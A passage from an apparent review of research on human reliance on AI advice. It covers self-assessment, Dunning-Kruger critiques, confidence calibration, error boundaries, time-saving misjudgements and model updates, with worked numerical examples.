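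### Overestimation and reliance

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who think too highly of their own answers reject good advice. The 249 participants, recruited online, read short passages and answered a question about the logic of each by choosing from four options. For example, they had to choose the statement that would most strengthen a physician's argument about ulcer rates. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer.

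The researchers set the recommendations in advance so that four were correct and two were wrong in each batch of six. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers subtracted the actual number from this estimate and sorted people by the result. In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. The table uses two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. RAIR measures how often people accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, and RSR measures how often they keep a correct first answer against wrong advice.

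| First batch | Underestimated themselves | Estimated correctly | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

He and colleagues concluded that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. Under-reliance may also cause people to be counted as overestimating themselves, because the same six answers determined both measures. Rejecting correct advice lowers a person's score, which makes a given estimate of it more likely to be too high.

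The RSR figures are also hard to reconcile with excessive self-confidence, which should make people keep their right answers more often. However, RSR is based on at most two cases per person, because only two recommendations in each batch were wrong. The score estimates are also hard to interpret, because participants made them after receiving advice. A person who accepted a wrong recommendation and believed it was right would count as overestimating themselves, although they had overestimated the AI.

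Between the two batches, half of the participants took a tutorial in which they answered four more questions and saw the correct answers, with an explanation of why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four, so the tutorial also showed participants that the AI made mistakes. Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, and their reliance on the AI also changed.

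| | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **37 people who first underestimated themselves** | 73% → 55% | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.72 → 0.30 |
| **50 people who first overestimated themselves** | 46% → 51% | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.52 |

The declines in the first row were statistically significant, but the improvements in the second row did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. He and colleagues suggest that people who had underestimated themselves learned they were better than they thought, saw the AI make mistakes, and then trusted themselves too much.

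Chance could produce much the same changes without any tutorial. If everyone had the same 60% chance of getting each question right, and everyone estimated their score at four out of six, luck alone would divide them into the same three groups.

| | Share of people | Accuracy in first batch | Expected accuracy in second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated themselves (5 or 6 right) | 23% | 87% | 60% |
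| Estimated correctly (4 right) | 31% | 67% | 60% |
| Overestimated themselves (3 or fewer right) | 46% | 42% | 60% |

These invented people differ only in luck, which does not carry over to the second batch. A group chosen for extreme scores will usually score closer to the average next time, an effect called regression to the mean. In the experiment, both groups also moved towards the overall average of 57%.

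The same objection applies to the improvement in self-assessment. In the invented case, which has no tutorial, the average misjudgement among people who were wrong about their first score still falls by 0.43 questions, from 1.39 to 0.96. It fell by 0.53 in the experiment.

Some participants answered the same four questions without feedback, but the before-and-after comparison covers only those who took the tutorial. When He and colleagues compared all participants on the second batch, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy, RAIR or RSR, so it is uncertain whether it helped people who overestimated themselves or harmed those who underestimated themselves.

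### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The experiment by He and colleagues built on a well-known finding by Kruger and Dunning. In their 1999 studies, people took tests of humour, grammar and logic and judged how they had done compared with others. Participants in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high, according to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). High performers tended to underestimate their standing slightly.

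Kruger and Dunning explained this as a double burden. Answering a question correctly often takes the same skill as recognising a wrong answer, so people who lack that skill make more mistakes and notice fewer of them. A study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which 73% of the lowest scorers overestimated their results, compared with 11% of the highest scorers.

The main objection is that this pattern can appear even if everyone is equally good at judging themselves. One reason is regression to the mean, because the bottom quarter on any test includes people who were unlucky that day. Another is the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. Suppose everyone first guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, then adjusts that guess by one-fifth of the distance between their true percentile and the 50th.

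| Quarter of test-takers | True average percentile | Own estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

All of these people have the same weak information about themselves and use it in the same way. The lowest scorers misjudge themselves the most only because their true position is furthest from the estimate they all start from. A chart of the average estimate for each quarter of scorers therefore can't show that unskilled people are worse at judging themselves.

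Some of the pattern survives this objection, because overconfidence does depend on difficulty. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) found in an experiment that people of low ability were the most overconfident at the middle and high levels of the task. The paper attributes this to the hard-easy effect, in which people are more overconfident on hard tasks than on easy ones. The same task is harder for a person with less ability, so the result can be explained without assuming that unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own performance.

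The image experiments of Fügener and colleagues also suggest that difficulty affects how well people judge their own accuracy. On hard images, certainty stopped following accuracy. Regression to the mean does not explain this, because the researchers measured each image's difficulty in one group of people and certainty in another, so luck in the first group could not affect the second group's ratings.

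Low performers may also know something about their own limits. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* cites a 2011 study in which Miller and Geraci found that weaker students overestimated their performance more than stronger students did but had less confidence in those estimates.

Researchers still disagree about who is most overconfident. In July 2026, a summary on Neuroscience News' *Dunning-Kruger* page described an analysis that corrected for regression to the mean and for the variability of test scores. The analysis found overconfidence at every level of performance, most of all among high performers. Such corrections depend on an estimate of how much of each score is luck, so different estimates can lead to different conclusions.

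Low performers who wrongly believe they are more accurate than an AI will reject its good advice, whether their overconfidence comes from lacking a special skill for judging their own accuracy or from a general optimism. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Teaching them the task might help if they cannot recognise their mistakes, while a general optimism might need only a correction to their average confidence.

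### Self-assessment with a chatbot

In these experiments, people either formed an answer themselves or handed the case over completely. People using a chatbot often work out an answer together with it, so it is less clear whose accuracy they are judging.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with a ChatGPT window open beside the questions. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, participants got about 13 right and overestimated their score by about four points. They scored about three points higher than a reference population that had taken the test without AI. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings.

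The three-point gain is only an estimate of ChatGPT's effect because the reference population was not a randomly assigned control group. The overestimation alone does not show that using AI made self-assessment worse, since people often overestimate their results on logic tests without AI. It is safer to conclude that people did better with ChatGPT but still misjudged how well they had done.

The error may also come more from misjudging ChatGPT than from misjudging oneself. A participant who copied every answer from ChatGPT and believed it was infallible would predict a score of 20. If ChatGPT then got 13 right, the participant would have overestimated the joint result by seven, even if they knew how few problems they could solve alone. To tell these errors apart, researchers would have to ask participants separately how accurate their own unaided answers and ChatGPT's answers were.

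Fernandes and colleagues also used a computational model to estimate how accurately different people judged their performance. Without AI, low performers on this task usually judge themselves less accurately than high performers do. This difference disappeared among the ChatGPT users. A simple explanation is that ChatGPT supplied many of the answers, so scores no longer measured people's own skill very well. If so, the result is weak evidence that less skilled people had become better judges of themselves.

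Aalto University's press statement *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a "reversal" of the Dunning-Kruger effect, because people with higher AI literacy were more overconfident. This is not strictly a reversal, since AI literacy is different from skill at logic problems. The statement also describes these participants as considering themselves more AI literate. People who rate their knowledge of AI generously may also rate their test results generously, which would produce a correlation even if learning about AI had no effect on self-assessment.

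Some of the same researchers have since tested whether it matters how a chatbot presents its reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw its full reasoning before the answer, and another saw a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. People who saw the summary solved about as many problems as people who saw only the answer.

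### Confidence that follows the AI's

An AI can also change how sure people feel about their own judgement. In a randomised experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and this shift persisted after the AI was no longer involved. The shift made most participants' self-confidence less well calibrated, and poor calibration was associated with inappropriate reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, adds that immediate feedback reduced the shift but did not remove it.

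"Alignment" here means that the person's confidence becomes more like the AI's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez studied a different kind of alignment. If people adopt the AI's confidence, their own confidence becomes less useful as separate evidence.

A doctor who knows she is right on 70% of cases might work with a classifier that is right on 80% but displays 90% confidence. At first she follows it when they disagree. If her confidence in her own answers then rises to 85%, and she learns that the classifier's true accuracy is 80%, she will wrongly conclude that she is more accurate than it is. Once she no longer has the classifier, she may also ask colleagues for help too rarely.

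In this example her confidence rises by the same amount in every case. This harms calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged, because her answers keep the same order from least to most confident. If her confidence instead follows the AI's from case to case, discrimination may also improve, if the AI's confidence is higher on easy cases than on hard ones, or worsen, if the AI is confident on the cases she tends to get wrong.

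Self-confidence can also help people use AI well. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers reported 936 examples of using generative AI. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. These are self-reports, so the survey doesn't show whether the confident workers were right to be confident or found more of the AI's errors.

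### Misjudged time savings

People use chatbots to save time as well as to get better answers, so they also have to predict how long a task will take with and without one. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026) studied these predictions in three experiments with 2,691 people in total. The 24 tasks were short and simple, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. The chatbot was based on a large language model.

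In one experiment, researchers asked some people to predict how long tasks would take and randomly assigned others to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted quite accurately how long the tasks would take without AI, so most of the error came from their beliefs about working with the chatbot. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than waiting for the reply and reading it. On the easier version of each task, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than people without it.

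People overestimated how much effort the chatbot would save because they overestimated the effort of working without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they predicted an effort of 2.66 without AI, but those who did the tasks alone reported 2.36. Their prediction for working with AI was almost exact, at 1.76 compared with a reported 1.74. The chatbot still saved some effort in this experiment, so someone who values saving effort could reasonably use it even when it saves no time.

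Yu and colleagues also report that people underestimate how often they use AI. In a separate experiment, participants used the chatbot on 47% of tasks, while another group had chosen it for only 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. However, the researchers had asked the second group how they would "prefer" to complete each task, not how they actually would. Yu and colleagues also compared two different groups, as they acknowledge, so the results cannot show that any individual misjudged their own behaviour.

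Using the chatbot did not correct these beliefs. In the last experiment, people were assigned to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. Two tasks give people little to learn from, so the result may not hold for someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year.

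### Whether confidence and performance come apart

Koch combines many of these findings in a proposal called "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling", a response to the popular claim that AI simply makes the Dunning-Kruger effect stronger. Koch argues that AI improves people's output much more than their understanding. In this account, people then judge their ability by the quality of the output, so their confidence rises with it while their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

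The best evidence is for the gap between output and understanding. Koch cites a field experiment with 994 students (Bastani et al., 2024), some of whom practised with tutors built on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Students with an unrestricted version did 48% better during practice, but scored 17% lower than the control group when they later worked without AI. A version designed to protect learning raised practice results by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that students who had practised with unrestricted access did not recognise their decline in the unaided exam.

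There is less evidence for the claim about calibration. The ChatGPT study by Fernandes and colleagues shows that people can improve their results and still overestimate them, but it does not establish that their calibration would have been better without AI. The experiment by Li and colleagues provides closer evidence. Seeing an AI's confidence impaired most people's calibration, but this does not show that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce.

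This explanation for the confidence is mostly conjecture. To test it, researchers could vary how polished an AI's answers look while keeping the share of right answers the same, and ask people how well they would do alone. Koch's paper contains no new data, and its diagrams of the proposed process are schematic. It offers three predictions for future experiments, including that AI will often improve output more than calibration when quality is easy to judge superficially but the reasoning is hard to inspect.

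The proposal also allows many outcomes. Koch expects decoupling to be weaker in people with domain expertise or outside feedback, and uses the same model to explain both over-reliance and under-reliance. This flexibility may be realistic, but it makes the model hard to disprove unless researchers specify in advance which error they expect in each situation.

In *SCAN*, a framework for deciding which tasks to give to AI, Tsim and Gutoreva (2026) describe a consistent pattern in which people who rely more on generative AI detect fewer of its errors without becoming less confident. They cite Fernandes and colleagues among their evidence, but that study mainly found that people overestimated how many answers they had got right. This overestimate does not show whether people missed the AI's errors or made their own.

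## What people know about the model

To decide whether to follow an AI, people have to compare its accuracy with their own. They learn how accurate it is from published figures, from the confidence it displays, and from watching it succeed and fail.

### Average accuracy, error boundaries and confidence

A person can use a model's average accuracy alone to decide whether to rely on it if the model is better than they are on every kind of case, or worse on every kind. Otherwise, they also need to know where the model fails.

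*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls this pattern of successes and failures the model's error boundary. Formally, it is a function that takes a case and the model's answer and returns "true" if the answer is right. It differs from the decision boundary, which for a mole classifier separates the moles it labels melanoma from those it labels benign. People form their own version of the error boundary, but only from features they can see.

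Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and it errs only on young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor can remember this rule. The rule is harder to remember if the model also errs on older patients with high blood pressure. And if the model is wrong about most young patients with low blood pressure but right about a few, for no reason she can see, no rule will let her know exactly when to overrule it. Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary parsimonious if a simple rule describes it, and stochastic if the rule leaves some errors unpredictable.

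To test how people learn error boundaries, they built a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked objects on an assembly line with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker either accepted Marvin's answer or pressed a button that supplied the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. On average, accepting earned more than pressing the button only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

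Workers did better when Marvin's errors followed one combination of two features, such as "small" and "circle", than when they followed two such combinations. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. Marvin failed on all small circles in one worker's game, but she took about 45 rounds to start rejecting them regardless of colour. She first learned to reject only the red ones, then learned to reject the blue ones after accepting some by mistake. She mistakenly accepted another red one before she began rejecting them all.

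These results may exaggerate how well people learn, because the researchers removed the worst-performing quarter of workers. The game also gave feedback after every decision and required no skill at the task itself, so workers could focus fully on Marvin's errors.

Many systems also show a confidence score with each answer. If people know how accurate the model is at each confidence level, they may not need to know the error boundary, because a low score indicates that the model may be wrong. Even badly calibrated scores can help if people learn to correct them, for example by reading 90% as 70%.

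### Judging a model by whether it agrees

People often get no feedback on a model's accuracy, or get it only years later, as with long-term investments. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tests whether people in this situation judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

Their participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, once before seeing the model's prediction and once after. The researchers chose the first 20 cases from those on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly agreed, although the popular answer was sometimes wrong. They set the model's predictions to match the popular answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. They used ten further cases to measure how willing people were to follow the model.

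When people knew nothing about the model's accuracy, the level of agreement significantly affected their reliance. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 events. Reliance then depended mostly on this figure, and agreement no longer had a clear effect.

A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed and disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less when they disagreed with it on cases they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed. So reliance depended on more than how often people and the model agreed.

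Agreement can be good evidence of accuracy if people know how accurate they are themselves. As before, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the person and the model are right on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of agreement is $A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Someone who knows $A$ and $p$ can therefore work out the model's accuracy:

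$$q = \frac{A + p - 1}{2p - 1}$$

Suppose this person is right on 70% of the cases they feel sure about but believes the figure is 95%. They work with two hypothetical models. Model A is right on 90% of these cases, and its errors are independent of the person's. Model B is right on 75%, including every case the person gets right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 75% |
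| Agreement with the person | 66% | 95% |
| Accuracy estimated by someone who believes they are right on 95% | 68% | 100% |
| Accuracy estimated by someone who knows they are right on 70% | 90% | No possible value |

The overconfident person concludes that Model A, the better model, is poor and that Model B, the worse one, is perfect. They will keep their own answers when Model A disagrees, although Model A is right in 79% of those cases. Someone who knows their own accuracy will estimate Model A's accuracy correctly. They can also tell that Model B shares their mistakes, because it agrees with them on more than 70% of cases, which a model with independent errors could not do.

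Lu and Yin also warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models that could correct them. They see another risk in ignoring one's agreement with a model once an accuracy figure is available, since agreement can still help distinguish reliable models from unreliable ones.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

When people get feedback on an AI's answers, they can compare its confidence with its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well 200 people could do this over 50 rounds. In each round, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and then found out. Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the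 confidence figures meant.

The simulated AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence figures meant something different in each. In the well-centred version, a figure above 50% usually meant that the answer was right. That threshold was about 75% in the overconfident version and about 25% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, a high figure meant that the AI was probably wrong.

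| AI's confidence | Accuracy of judgements in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the displayed confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ of the probability that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

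Here $b$ is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate whatever confidence the AI displays, and $w$ is confidence sensitivity, the weight a person gives to the displayed confidence. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes the displayed confidence at face value. Someone with $w=0$ ignores it, and someone with a negative $w$ treats high confidence as a bad sign.

After each round, people compare their estimate with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is $\delta = g - v$, and both quantities change in proportion to it:

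$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,\delta \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of each change, and they can differ between rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong.

At the start, fitted baseline trust averaged 0.60 and sensitivity averaged 0.69, so a typical participant read 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%. If the overconfident AI then displays 90% and is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. At the average learning rates after an error for participants with this AI, 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, trust falls to 0.19 and sensitivity to 0.59. The participant now reads 50% as 55% and 90% as 82%, so one confident mistake has lowered their trust in everything the AI displays.

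By the last round, baseline trust in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9, while sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. At a sensitivity of 2.8, people treated 60% confidence from the AI as 32%, and 80% as 88%. They had learned to distrust the AI's moderate confidence but still believe its high confidence, which was a good way to use this AI.

The reversed figures were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these participants' average sensitivity was almost exactly zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned to treat it as a bad one.

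The experiment made learning unusually easy. An ideal observer using only the AI's confidence could have judged whether its answers were right with 97% accuracy. Participants also received immediate feedback and had no opinions of their own about the dots to distract them. At work, a person who sees the outcome of one case in ten, months later, would have far less to learn from.

### One system, several tasks

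People may use one chatbot for several tasks, and its accuracy may differ widely between them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people's beliefs about such a system carry over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 people did three tasks in random order with what appeared to be a single AI. A script made the AI right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures.

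Each task had ten cases. Participants either answered each case themselves or let the AI answer it, then saw the correct answer. After every case, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next one.

When the task changed, people carried over some of their belief about how often the AI was right. Each additional 10 points in their estimate at the end of one task went with about 3 more points at the start of the next. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the AI was right 40% of the time would therefore start the next task about 12 points lower than someone who finished at 80%.

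Biswas and colleagues treat this carryover as irrational because they assume that a rational person would reset their beliefs for an unrelated task. But participants had good reason to think the tasks were related, since the same system performed all of them, and a system that fails at grammar may well be poor generally. The carryover was unhelpful in this experiment because the researchers had set the system's accuracy separately for each task, which participants had no way of knowing.

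Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. Participants also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own and didn't fully learn its strengths and weaknesses.

Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared people's changes of belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The calculation represents a person's prior belief as a number of imagined earlier cases. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen four cases. If the AI then makes a mistake, Bayes' rule lowers the belief by 0.70/5, or 14 points, to 56%. People in the experiment changed their beliefs by about half as much as the rule required, which would leave this person at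 about 63%.

The researchers estimated how firmly people held their beliefs by asking what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The result therefore partly means that people changed their minds less than they had predicted. Some of these predictions were inconsistent, and the strictest analysis used only 3,430 changes of belief. Random error in the remaining predictions could also make people appear to react too weakly.

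These beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer. The odds of letting it answer were about 21% higher for each additional 10 points of belief in its accuracy and about 14% lower for each additional 10 points of self-confidence, holding the other constant. People therefore weighed the AI's accuracy against their own, as the decision rule requires, but their estimates came partly from a different task.

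### First impressions

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the final belief. If one person sees five right answers followed by five wrong ones, and another sees the same answers in reverse, they should end up with the same opinion of the AI. Halfway through, however, even ideal learners would disagree. If both started by estimating the AI's accuracy at 50%, as firmly as if they had already seen one right answer and one wrong one, the first would now estimate it at 86% and the second at 14%.

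In a 2021 experiment, Nourani and colleagues tested whether the order in which people see an AI tool's strengths and weaknesses affects how they use it. Participants used a video-analysis tool to check whether cooks had followed kitchen rules. The tool was reliable for some rules and unreliable for others, and the researchers varied which rules came first. People who saw the tool's strengths first made more errors later because they trusted it too much. People who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated the tool. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes such underestimation as an exception to people's general tendency to overestimate AI.

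Caution reduced errors in a task where people could check the video for themselves. If the AI were much more accurate than its users, the same caution would make them reject good advice, so it doesn't follow that designers should always show a system's weaknesses first.

### Feeling able to predict a model

People may think they have learned how a model behaves when they have not. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people how a classifier labelled the mood of sentences as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. Participants also rated statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner."

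People's ratings of the classifier's predictability were almost unrelated to how well they predicted its outputs, with a correlation of 0.05. When the researchers added random noise to the classifier, people predicted its outputs less well but rated it just as predictable as before. People who saw an explanation as highlighted words rated the classifier as more predictable than people who saw the same information as a bar chart, but they predicted its outputs no better.

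In a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the classifier did predict it moderately more accurately, while those who trusted it more predicted it less well. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own sense of each sentence's mood, which gave them a false impression of understanding the classifier.

Knowledge of how a system works can have a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that suggested the next sentence. All of them watched a video about using the assistant, and half saw a version that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions.

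People who had seen the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But they accepted a higher proportion of flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The result needs repeating, since a pilot study with eight people had found the opposite. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others.

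The explanation may also have been of the wrong kind. A writer who knows that a language model predicts likely words cannot tell from that which of its sentences contain a mistake. She needs to know the model's error boundary, meaning where it fails, and researchers have tested ways of teaching people this.

### Generalising from a language model's answers

Nobody can try a language model on everything they might use it for, so users have to guess how it will do on other questions from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of guessing the human generalization function. They collected 19,000 examples of how people generalised from a model's right and wrong answers, across 79 tasks from two large collections of test questions.

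People generalised consistently, so a computer model could predict their guesses. The language models did not always succeed where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to use them for.

This is possible because people also trust a better model more. In an invented example, people decide which of 100 questions to give to each of two models. Each right answer earns one point.

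| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers if people used it for all 100 questions | 60 | 80 |
| Questions people choose to give it | 20 | 60 |
| Right and wrong answers on these | 19 and 1 | 51 and 9 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 18 | 42 |
| Score if a mistake costs 10 points | 9 | −39 |

People know when to use the weaker model, so they seldom give it a question it can't answer. When they see the stronger model succeed, they use it more widely, including on questions where it fails. The stronger model is therefore the better choice only when mistakes do little harm. A later model might avoid this problem, but only if its accuracy improved enough to justify the additional trust.

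People often base these guesses on the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Human difficulty is a good guide to what other people can do, since someone who cannot add fractions will probably struggle with calculus. But language models have failed to count the letters in common words while summarising large amounts of text well. A user may therefore wrongly conclude that a model can't summarise after seeing it miscount, or trust it to count after seeing a good summary.

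Dreyfuss and Raux tested this assumption in research presented in 2025. They found that people rated an AI's accuracy lower after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one, according to Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. People's sense of difficulty is sometimes a useful guide. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict which images an AI would misclassify, but it also notes mistakes they did not expect.

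Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors on easy tasks also make people less willing to use an AI. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The auction rules made it best to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

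| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid if the tool succeeded as often as before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows what a risk-neutral person would bid if they multiplied the reward by the success rate they saw. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents between the best and worst groups, while the calculated bids fell by 20. This fits the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people react too weakly to evidence. But participants had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their own ability to instruct the tool.

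Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. Easy failures did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard failures did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures.

The average bid can't show whether people learned the tool's error boundary. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams would bid less for those and more for complex ones. Someone who learned the opposite pattern would do the reverse, and both could have the same average bid. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with unusual weaknesses if they can see clearly what those weaknesses are. They propose testing this with error patterns that are harder to notice.

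### How convincing an answer looks

Language models usually answer in prose, and readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers can estimate a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared this internal confidence with readers' confidence in the answers, on multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

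Researchers have described two gaps between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. The calibration gap is the difference between the two levels of confidence. If the model's internal confidence averages 65% and readers' confidence averages 85%, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model's confidence and readers' confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Even when the model's internal confidence differs between right and wrong answers, readers may miss the difference if the model explains both in equally assured language.

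Readers overestimated how accurate the models' answers were when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A user who asks for more detail to check an answer may therefore become more convinced without learning anything about whether it is right.

When the researchers reworded the explanations to better match the model's internal confidence, both gaps shrank. So people misjudge a model's accuracy partly because its text does not convey its internal confidence. Rewording helps only to the extent that this confidence is accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, wording that matches that confidence will mislead readers. The experiments used models available by 2024, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for current ones.

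### When the model changes

Developers regularly replace a model with a new version. What people learned about the old version may not apply to the new one, even if the new one is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year of use that she can trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. An update that improves the AI overall can introduce errors on these patients.

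Suppose half of the doctor's patients are elderly and she is right on 85% of all patients without help. At first, she follows the AI on elderly patients and decides for herself on younger ones.

| | AI right on elderly patients | AI right on younger patients | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 96% | 64% | 80% | 90.5% |
| New version, doctor keeps her old habit | 75% | 99% | 87% | 80% |
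| New version, doctor learns where it fails | 75% | 99% | 87% | 92% |

The AI improves by 7 points, but the doctor's results fall by more than 10 points until she changes her habit. If she doesn't know about the update, she may change it slowly even with perfect reasoning. She has seen the old version give the right answer for 192 of 200 elderly patients. If she adds the new results to this record, she will need about 220 more elderly patients before the AI's combined accuracy falls to her own 85%. If she knows about the update, she can set the old record aside and start a new one.

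*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* proposes that developers train new versions of a model to be compatible with what users have learned, by penalising updates that conflict with it. Developers can then choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. An update that corrects old errors without adding new ones does users little harm, because advice they have learned to trust remains trustworthy, though they may still overrule the AI on cases it now gets right.

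Chatbot users may not notice when the underlying model changes. Seymour and colleagues note that companies build the same few language models into many products, often without making the model or its version clear. They interviewed 20 students at a British university who were using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser for the first time. Many believed that Copilot would keep giving the same answer to a question as long as its sources stayed the same. Participants also often blamed their own wording when Copilot failed to find what they wanted. Users who do this may respond to a worse version by rewording their questions, without lowering their opinion of the model.

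## What people know about the data behind the model

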